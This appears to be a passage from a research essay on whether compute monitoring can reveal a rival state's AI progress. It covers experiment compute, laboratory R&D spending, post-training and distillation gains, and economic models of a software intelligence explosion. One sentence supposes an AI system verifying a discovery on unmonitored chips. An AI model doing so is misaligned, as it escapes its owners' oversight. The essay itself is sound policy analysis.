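Barnett therefore treats the totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used. They may have needed less, because the teams in the catalogue mostly worked when compute was plentiful. With less of it, they would have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones sooner and left their chips idle less often. They might also have looked for methods that take less compute to develop and are more useful in small models.

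Unreported failures matter more when each experiment takes more compute. Suppose a team tries 20 ideas, uses the same compute on each and keeps one. If each attempt takes 10²⁰ FLOP, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is 20 times what the paper would report, but a machine with eight H100s could still do it in about a week at 40% of full rate. If each attempt takes 10²³ FLOP, the total is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to occupy 1,000 H100s for two months. The compute used on failures therefore does little to make a Transformer-sized discovery visible, but it could make a search for Chinchilla-sized discoveries quite easy to notice.

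### Did the largest advances need large experiments?

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) defends a stronger version of step 2. The essay presents research Josephson did with Sanderson and others, but also goes further than their experiments with small models. Josephson writes that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate", and guesses that compute-dependent advances account for about 99% of the total gain.

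The essay was about whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly without more chips. If the value of the best ideas can be seen only in large experiments, even a very large number of brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for compute. A state's hope of monitoring a rival's research through its chips depends on much the same assumption.

A critic called the claim false in a comment on the copy that Josephson cross-posted to a discussion forum. The critic mainly argued that researchers can discover a method at small scale even if it helps most at large scale, as long as they can predict how the benefit will grow. According to the critic, researchers first developed the essay's three largest advances (the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention) in experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude below a frontier training run. The critic suspects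 that the first successful tests were 5 to 100 times smaller still.

The record mostly supports the critic's claim that finding new methods takes little compute. Barnett puts the total compute for the Transformer paper, including all side experiments, at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues found that in small runs, near 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer was already about six times as efficient as an LSTM. Sanderson and colleagues trace the idea behind mixture-of-experts to 1991 and note that it was useful in fairly small models by 2017. But making it work in the largest models took further inventions, such as ways to divide the experts among many chips.

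Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, is an especially weak example for Josephson's argument. Josephson says its benefits were not obvious at first because researchers tested it on small models. But in a later version of their paper, Sanderson and colleagues report that in those original 2019 tests, it cut the time to generate each token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds on an ordinary translation task, a twelvefold improvement. The benefit was therefore already measurable in those tests. The nanoGPT experiments measured how efficiently the model learned, which multi-query attention is not supposed to improve. The critic adds that an engineer can calculate the memory saving for a large model from its design, without training anything.

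Josephson's argument about validation is stronger. The critic accepts that today's versions of these methods probably depended on larger experiments, though it's unclear how much the refinements added. For example, Barnett's catalogue lists DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts as taking 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to develop. The critic also accepts that the three examples are unrepresentative. A very large gain is easier to notice, so researchers are likely to find it earlier and with less compute. The secret methods now used at leading laboratories may be much harder to judge from small runs.

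In the essay, Josephson answers a similar objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few experiments are frontier-sized. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. A leading laboratory may now consider an experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s small, but it is far larger than most independent researchers can afford. Experiments of this size may be enough to identify promising methods without a frontier run.

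This reply is plausible, and it brings the two sides much closer to agreement. A hundred H100s running at 40% of their full rate can perform about 10²³ FLOP in a month, roughly what the Chinchilla research took. But the reply weakens the case for monitoring, because a hundred chips would be easy to miss. Even if Step 2 is true in Josephson's sense, and compute-rich laboratories make most of the discoveries, an outside observer could see no sign of them.

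The remaining disagreement is about how well small experiments predict results at larger scale. Another reader of Josephson's post pointed out that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from experiments that used a thousandth of the compute. If laboratories can do the same for new methods, they can settle most questions about a 10²⁶ FLOP run with experiments of 10²³ FLOP. But choosing between two methods is harder than predicting how a known one will scale, because researchers must estimate two curves, and a small error in either slope can reverse the ranking at a thousand times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues ran careful scaling experiments at a well-funded laboratory and still recommended the wrong balance between model size and data.

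Lower loss is also only a proxy for what developers want. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on OpenAI's public discussion of that model, quotes a speaker who says that loss is predictable but that lower loss improves intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". A developer can therefore forecast a model's loss correctly without knowing whether the model will be worth having.

### What laboratories spend on experiments

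People who have trained frontier models tend to stress how often small tests mislead. Alex Paino, for example, said that some ideas for GPT-4.5 looked good only at small scale. Epoch AI holds that researchers could have come up with, or did come up with, reasoning training and reinforcement learning from human feedback at smaller scales, but had to scale them up to learn whether they would work.

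Before training GPT-4.5, OpenAI did a lot of this checking. *GPT 4.5* quotes a speaker as saying that the team had "a number of very large de-risking runs". A de-risking run is a trial, smaller than the final run, that tests whether a planned combination of methods and software works.

Such a trial can also catch problems that have little to do with whether an idea is right in principle. GPT-4.5 needed more chips than OpenAI had in any one cluster, so the company had to train it across several and change parts of its software. The team also describes a fault that caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps. Problems like these may never come up in a short experiment on eight chips.

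Spending figures give a rough idea of how much compute goes into research and development. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of the models it released. The newest comparison across companies, Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), adds two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It compares the spending they had to disclose when they went public in January 2026 with the estimated cost of training the models each company released.

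| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of a final run by dividing its FLOP by the speed of the chips, adjusting for chips rarely running at full speed, and multiplying by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. The results are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose plausible cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share drops to about 12%.

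The remaining 77–90% of the spending went only partly to testing new methods, because it also covered generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so their share of actual FLOP is probably lower than their share of spending.

Even so, the sums are large compared with the cost of any one experiment. An experiment of 10²³ FLOP costs about $225,000 on chips that run at a quarter of full speed and cost $2 an hour. MiniMax spent about $109 million on R&D compute outside its final runs, which would have paid for nearly 500 such experiments. OpenAI's roughly $4.5 billion would have paid for 20,000. Neither company spent the money quite this way, but a well-funded laboratory can easily afford to test ideas at the scale of the most expensive entries in Barnett's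 catalogue.

Compute budgets have grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That total covers serving customers as well as research, and there is no newer estimate of the split.

All this spending doesn't show that experiments are necessary for discovery, because the record of who discovered what can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of talent. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that many of the most notable innovations, including modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which have a great deal of compute. But these companies can also pay for the best researchers. Epoch AI puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing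 power. A shortage of compute may also help discovery in some ways, since a laboratory with few chips has more reason to gamble on an unusual method that would save a lot of compute.

A developer behind the frontier can skip part of the search for new methods by learning which ideas worked for others. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier should therefore spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to confirm or reject the prediction, though both Chinese developers evidently still had plenty to test themselves.

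### Which stage would be large enough to notice

Having an idea takes negligible compute, and a first test often takes 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. A machine with eight H100s running at 40% of its peak rate can do 10²¹ FLOP in under four days. Someone watching data centres from outside would have no reason to notice such a test. That includes the first test of the Transformer, the most valuable method in the catalogue.

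With around 10²³ FLOP, a laboratory can compare methods across a range of model sizes and fit scaling curves, as the Chinchilla paper did. That much compute takes about a hundred H100s running for a month. An inspector with access to a company's records could find such a project, but it would be hard to detect with satellite images or power data.

Confirming a method at larger scale is the first stage that needs a lot of hardware. The 10²⁴ FLOP that Barnett projects for 2028 would occupy 1,000 H100s for about a month. A de-risking run a tenth the size of a 10²⁶ FLOP frontier run would occupy 10,000 for the same time. A state with no known cluster of this size would have to buy, build or rent one, and an observer might notice that.

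At an established laboratory, the same work could go unnoticed among many other experiments, since a thousand H100s are 2% of a 50,000-chip cluster. The work could also be done elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. An observer who watched only the leading laboratories would miss most of the places where someone could run a thousand-chip test.

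The compute needed to find a new method also depends on how large its gain is. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. A 10× improvement can show up in a crude test, but a 1.2× improvement can easily disappear in the random variation between training runs, so a laboratory that relies on many such small gains has to run a lot of careful experiments.

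This makes strategic warning harder, because the sudden large gains that a government would most want to know about may need the least compute to find. Steady progress from many small gains creates a large and continuing demand for experiment compute, and an observer can allow for it by assuming that the trend will continue. One reader of Josephson's post imagined an AI system that stumbles on a method with a sudden large gain and verifies it on unmonitored chips. The more of that gain that appeared only in a large final run, the harder it would be for the system's owner to keep the advantage hidden.

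## Gains from post-training and distillation

Post-training gains that require little compute are the most serious objection to step 1. If a few days of post-training on a small cluster can add as much capability as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, an observer who has correctly measured all of a rival's large runs will still underestimate the rival's capabilities.

The objection matters at the frontier too. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that they caused the acceleration, but extending the earlier trend would have predicted about half the progress that followed.

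### How post-training adds capability

Fine-tuning on good answers works like pre-training but uses far less text. The developer adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of those answers more probable. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, but they can change how it uses the mathematics it knows, for instance by teaching it to work in steps or use a calculator for arithmetic.

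In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, a typical procedure goes like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, often 16.
2. The checking program scores each correct attempt 1 and each wrong attempt 0.
3. The training software subtracts the average score from each attempt's score.
4. The software then adjusts the parameters to make the above-average attempts more probable and the others less so.

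If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. This is 81% for a problem it solves one time in ten, but under 2% for a problem it solves one time in a thousand. A weak model can therefore use a lot of compute on hard problems and learn almost nothing.

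Distillation is one way to teach a model successful reasoning that it would almost never produce by itself. A stronger model, the teacher, writes out solutions, and the developer fine-tunes the weaker model, the student, on them. Developers often distil first and then use reinforcement learning once the student succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts.

### Estimates from before reasoning models

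Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published results for more than a dozen techniques, without running experiments, and converted the results into compute-equivalent gains. They usually looked for a smaller model that used the technique and beat a larger one that didn't, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a minimum gain. Most of the techniques gave gains of more than 5× on some benchmark, and many gave more than 20×. Epoch AI later summarised the gains as usually 5–30× per technique.

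Toolformer is a typical example. Its developers fine-tuned a model with about 6 billion parameters to use tools such as a calculator, a calendar and a search engine. This took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.1% of the compute used to pre-train the model. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. It showed no significant improvement at translation, even though it could use a translation system.

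Davidson and colleagues counted both the one-time compute for fine-tuning, which was typically below 1% of pre-training compute, and any increase in the compute needed for each answer.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting (getting the model to reason in steps) | Over 9× on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
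| Verification (a fine-tuned copy picks the best of 100 answers) | Over 26× on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
| Learning from a teacher's explanations | About 10× on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT (training on human examples and preferences) | Over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many other language benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

These costs cover only the fine-tuning itself. They exclude human labour, the experiments researchers ran to develop each technique, and the compute used to train the teacher model.

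The estimates of individual gains are rough, and many apply only to a narrow set of tasks. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting using newer models, they found it was smaller. But even with a gain of 3× for 1% more compute, an observer who judges models by the size of their training runs would underestimate their capabilities.

Chain-of-thought prompting also had a large effect on later models. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, back to this technique. Researchers first got models to reason in steps just by changing the prompt, and OpenAI later trained the behaviour into o1. Schiestle and Imbrie argue that people outside the top laboratories can contribute to the frontier in this way, and that governments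 could watch such research communities for early signs of what future models will do. In this case, published research was a better guide to future models than counting chips could have been.

### Reasoning models and their cost at run time

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much o1 and similar models gained from reasoning. They fitted a curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1, then divided that by the compute used to train GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

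On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9×. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on.

These estimates depend on guesses about which model each reasoning model came from. OpenAI's o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The gain also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and benchmarks tend to use questions with clear answers, which suit reasoning models best.

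Part of the gain comes from using more compute per answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, which let Ho and Berg separate the effect of reasoning training from that of thinking for longer. They found that each contributed about half. Because gains multiply, splitting a 10× gain evenly gives about 3× each. Without extended thinking, the model generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking increased its output by another 10–20×.

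A government that wants to solve a few important problems can easily supply the extra run-time compute, because one user needs very little compared with pre-training. Running millions of copies would take many more chips, which an observer might notice. The extra compute therefore makes widespread use easier to detect but does little to reveal that the capability exists.

### Strong reasoning from a thousand examples

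In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how little data and compute it takes to produce a reasoning model. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They collected 59,029 questions, had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning and answer for each one, and selected 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety.

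Fine-tuning on those examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in that time, less than the total for the original Transformer paper.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, the model's score rose from 26.7% to 50%. The team then used software at run time to keep the model from ending its reasoning and insert the word "Wait". This raised the score to 56.7%, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview, the early version of o1. Thirty problems is a small test, but the model also improved from 84% to 93% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. On GPQA Diamond it rose from 49% to 59.6%, still well below o1-preview's 73.3%.

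When the team instead picked 1,000 examples at random, or only for length or variety, the AIME score was about 30 percentage points lower on average. Training on all 59,000 examples was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000. A full count of the compute would therefore include generating and filtering the larger set, though this is still little next to pre-training.

The team graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions as correct. The training still worked, which suggests that the examples mostly taught the model to reason at length and that it had already learned the mathematics.

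*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger improvement from a much smaller model. Researchers at Weibo, a Chinese social media company, post-trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. This took 3,900 chip-hours on H800s, a variant of the H100, and cost about $7,800 at rental prices. A machine with eight of these chips could do it in 20 days. The model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 4.3% to 74.4%, above the 70% scored by the original DeepSeek-R1, which has more than 400 times as many parameters. But on GPQA Diamond it scored only 46.7%, compared with 71.5% for R1.

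Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that the company's next model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME, level with DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion. The model again did worse on GPQA Diamond, scoring 70.2% against 91.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They suggest that a small model can hold the skills needed to solve problems whose answers can be checked, but that broad knowledge requires many more parameters.

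The Weibo results are strong evidence that a laboratory can build a model specialized in mathematics or coding using too little compute to detect, but much weaker evidence that it could build a model with broad abilities that way.

### Who trained the base model and the teacher

All three models depended on much larger pre-training runs that others had done. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on just a trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, more than 7,000 times the compute of the s1 fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues also relied on whatever compute Google had used to train Gemini. Weibo's $7,800 covers only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the company used strong teacher models to write solutions for its 3-billion-parameter model.

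The compute saved by distillation depends heavily on whether the teacher model's training is counted. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for 3% of BERT's training compute. Counting only the student's training, as is usual, gives a saving of more than 30×. But a developer who had neither model would need to train both, which would take 103% of BERT's training compute.

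Both figures are correct. The 103% includes the large training run that the capability required. For an observer monitoring the state that trains the student, the relevant figure is 3%, because that is all the training compute the state has to use. The run that used the other 100% may have happened earlier, on another company's chips in another country.

A strong base model also matters for reinforcement learning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems. On 240 test questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. The trained model mostly concentrated on strategies it had already used some of the time, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question.

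Those strategies may have been rare rather than new, since 16 attempts is a small sample. In mathematics especially, the base model often solved more problems than the trained one when each had 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task at which the base model rarely succeeded, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. So reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, but much of the benefit comes from making existing abilities more reliable. Greater reliability is still a large practical gain, because a user normally wants one good answer and can't check a thousand attempts.

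### Does reinforcement learning need scale?

Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning works very poorly, or not at all, below a certain scale, partly because weak models succeed too rarely. The Weibo models show that this threshold can be quite low in mathematics and coding. But Weibo first fine-tuned them on written-out solutions, which gave them useful behaviors that reinforcement learning alone might never have produced.

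The most direct evidence on scaling comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The researchers, at Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes. For each one, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of test problems the model solved, R, as a function of the compute used for reinforcement learning, C:

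R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling the recipe approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Training recipes differed in their performance ceilings. Making the calculations in the model's last layer more precise raised one recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. As in pre-training, small experiments can be misleading about which recipe is best, because some recipes that looked better with little compute lost their lead later. For example, letting the model reason for longer and training on larger batches of problems each slowed early progress but gave a better final result.

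The size of the base model also mattered. A large mixture-of-experts model needed one-sixth as much compute for reinforcement learning to outperform a model with 8 billion parameters. A state that has already trained a large model may therefore need less additional compute for the same improvement, which would make that improvement harder to detect by monitoring compute.

These results support step 1 more than step 2. The team ignored roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run when fitting the curves, because including them made the fits less stable. Most of the first comparisons took 3,500–4,000 GPU-hours, about three weeks on eight chips, and later ones took 16,000. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 140 chips for a month, and the team predicted its second half well from the first. The whole study used the equivalent of about 550 chips for a month. A laboratory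 outside the top few could do this work without building anything an observer would notice.

Frontier laboratories use far more compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute on o3 as on o1, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) forecast that if developers kept increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every few months, it would match the largest total training budgets, perhaps within a year. Growth would then have to slow to the general rate of about 4× a year.

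On that path, frontier post-training soon becomes another large run that an observer might be able to detect. But total training compute can be a misleading guide to capability. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier, weaker GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Reinforcement learning may also be hard to distinguish from serving customers, even when the run is large, because both consist largely of generating text on the same chips.

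### Why post-training has no clean scaling curve

Researchers can estimate how a pre-training method's gain changes with compute, but Forethought notes that no study has done this cleanly for reasoning training. The curves from Khatri and colleagues come close, but each is for a fixed base model and dataset and measures performance on problems like those in training. A government would need to know how the gain changes with the size of the base model and how well it carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

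Forethought points out that there is no agreed way to measure this carry-over. Reinforcement learning also comes last, after many decisions about data and earlier training that could affect the result, so a controlled experiment would need to hold many factors constant. Cheng and colleagues tested whether curves fitted early in a run could predict later performance, and found that the curves' reliability varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

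*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and argues that changes such as reinforcement learning can't really be expressed as gains in efficiency. For example, the base version of Weibo's smaller model scored zero on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the post-trained version scored 51.1%. A score of zero can't be used to estimate how much more pre-training would have produced the same result.

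Some evidence suggests that the gains grow with scale. Davidson and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting usually helped larger models more, and that some other techniques worked only on models that were large enough. But nobody knows how quickly the gains grow, so an observer who knows the size of a rival's base model still can't calculate how much post-training will improve it.

### What an observer could learn in three cases

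A state that has trained its own strong base model has already used most of the large-scale compute. An observer who detected that run would know that a jump in capability was possible, but not when to expect it. Davidson and colleagues advise developers to leave a safety margin for later improvements when judging a model's danger, and an observer could do the same. Ho and Berg's central estimate suggests allowing for about 10× the model's actual training compute on checkable tasks, and more if the state is likely to have unpublished methods. If the jump takes frontier-scale reinforcement learning, the state may need to buy more chips, which would be another sign, but fine-tuning alone may leave no sign.

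A state can skip pre-training by starting from open weights, the published parameters of a model that someone else trained, possibly in a third country. The remaining post-training can take little compute. Xu and colleagues estimate that the post-training of DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, which a cluster of 1,000 chips could do in about six days. Monitoring the state's data centres would probably give no warning. But the weights are public, so an observer can download the same model, apply the best known methods and measure how much it improves. This gives a useful lower estimate of what the state could do, though it would miss the effect of a secret method.

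When a state distils a rival's model, the rival has already paid for the teacher's training, and may also be the country doing the monitoring. Chip counts would again give little warning. Evidence is more likely to be in the teacher's usage records, because the student's developer has to request many answers. Muennighoff and colleagues needed about 59,000 answers from Gemini, while DeepSeek trained a distilled model of similar size on 800,000 examples. A company with many customers could easily overlook 59,000 requests, especially if they came from several accounts.

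Distillation does limit the size of the surprise. With its run-time technique, s1 scored 56.7% on the AIME, just below the 60% scored by the Gemini model it was distilled from. A country whose own model is the teacher knows roughly what the student could learn to do, so it is more likely to misjudge how soon its rival will catch up than how capable the rival's model will be. This is less certain if the rival follows distillation with reinforcement learning, which could make the student better than its teacher on problems with checkable answers.

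## Economic models of AI research with compute held fixed

The record of past AI research comes from a period when people did nearly all the work and the supply of compute grew every year, but neither condition has to last. AI systems already do part of the research, and export controls or an international agreement could leave a state with roughly the same number of chips for years. Several economists have therefore asked what would happen if a developer had a huge number of AI systems doing research but no additional chips. If each improvement in software helped those systems find the next one sooner, progress could keep accelerating on the same hardware. This scenario is known as a software intelligence explosion, and an observer who relied on chip counts would not detect it.

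### Two ways to combine algorithms and compute

The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares two simple models. In both, C is capability, A is the quality of a developer's algorithms and T is its training compute.

- Product model: C = A × T
- Ceiling model: C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms always help in the product model, but in the ceiling model they stop helping once A reaches T. The table shows worked examples of both models in arbitrary units.

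| Algorithm quality (A) | Product model, T = 10 | Ceiling model, T = 10 | Ceiling model, T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 20 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 400 |

With compute fixed at 10, improving algorithms from 5 to 100 raises capability twentyfold in the product model but only twofold in the ceiling model. Chip counts would therefore be a fairly good guide to capability under the ceiling model but a poor one under the product model.

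The ceiling model also implies that a developer whose algorithms have already reached 100 can quadruple its capability by doubling its compute, because the added compute lets it use methods it previously could not exploit. An observer who noticed the new chips but assumed the product model would expect capability only to double, and so would underestimate the gain.

For pre-training, the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against the product model, but they don't support a limit this strict. The researchers estimated a total gain of about 20× even at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

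### Would researchers turn to smaller runs?

In economics, directed technical change is the idea that inventors' incentives influence what they look for. AI researchers may have favoured methods for large training runs because compute was growing, and they might turn to methods for smaller ones if that growth stopped.

The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a hypothetical world in which researchers know exactly which designs would lead to superintelligence but don't have enough compute to use them. We don't live in that world partly because researchers short of compute have no incentive to look for such designs and no way to validate them. We can't infer from the historical record how many small-scale methods researchers would find if their compute stayed fixed, because the best-funded laboratories had little reason to look for them.

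Ho, writing for Epoch AI, suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, since otherwise someone would probably have found them already. Directed technical change weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because academics and hobbyists have long been limited to small runs. They have made real progress, much of it from better data, but they haven't found anything that lets a small run match the frontier across a broad range of tasks.

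A 2026 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI agents could do this kind of search. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the agents' attempt to speed up the training of nanoGPT, a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on AI use and experiments. METR estimated from interviews that human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and the returns to that labour fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from one run, and METR published them in July, before the release of today's best models. They are evidence that AI agents had trouble sustaining a search for small-scale gains in mid-2026, but probably not a good guide to how long that will last.

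### Can researchers substitute for experiments?

A laboratory with more researchers can design its experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones sooner and learn more from each result, but eventually the researchers may all be waiting for the same chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. If the elasticity is below 1, researchers and compute are complements, and adding researchers to a fixed stock of compute can speed up progress only up to a limit; if it is 1 or more, there is no such limit.

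Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this with a standard formula from economics. Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is the amount of research labour, each set to 1 today:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1 / (1 − ρ). If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, the term for labour shrinks towards zero as L grows, so Y can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). The table gives the speed of progress relative to today for several values.

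| Elasticity (ρ) | 10× the researchers | 1,000× the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (−1) | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 (−0.4) | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 (0) | 3.2× | 32× | No limit |

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute has little effect on the predicted speedup from a tenfold increase in researchers, but a large effect for a thousandfold increase. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply that the maximum speedup is between about 2× and 100×. An often-quoted estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing would cap progress at about six times today's speed.

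Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher limit in AI research. The estimates from other industries typically cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while AI could multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one.

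Better software can also let a laboratory run more experiments with the same compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level. A sceptic could object that only experiments close to frontier size matter, and that better software doesn't increase their number. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments that the world's compute could support fell because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute.

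That reply is weaker if gains depend on scale, because old methods could have hidden a slowdown in discoveries by helping more as runs grew larger.

### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies themselves. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for its research. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using a lot more of it per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. The equation, in logarithms, is:

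ln(research compute / staff) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage / price of compute)

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58, meaning that research compute per employee rose about 2.6% when wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute. By this estimate, a shortage of chips would not stop AI researchers from accelerating progress.

Whitfill and Wu then added each company's training compute to the equation, to allow for the possibility that experiments must grow with the largest models. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more near-frontier experiments.

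The results conflict because some models treat raw computation as the scarce input, while others treat near-frontier experiments as the scarce input. Suppose computation becomes five times cheaper while frontier training runs grow a hundredfold. A fixed amount of computation now costs a fifth as much, but an experiment at 1% of frontier size costs 20 times as much. Companies have spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If they need raw computation, they are buying more of an input that has become cheap, which suggests it can replace staff. If they need near-frontier experiments, they are spending more on an input that has become expensive, which suggests staff can't replace it.

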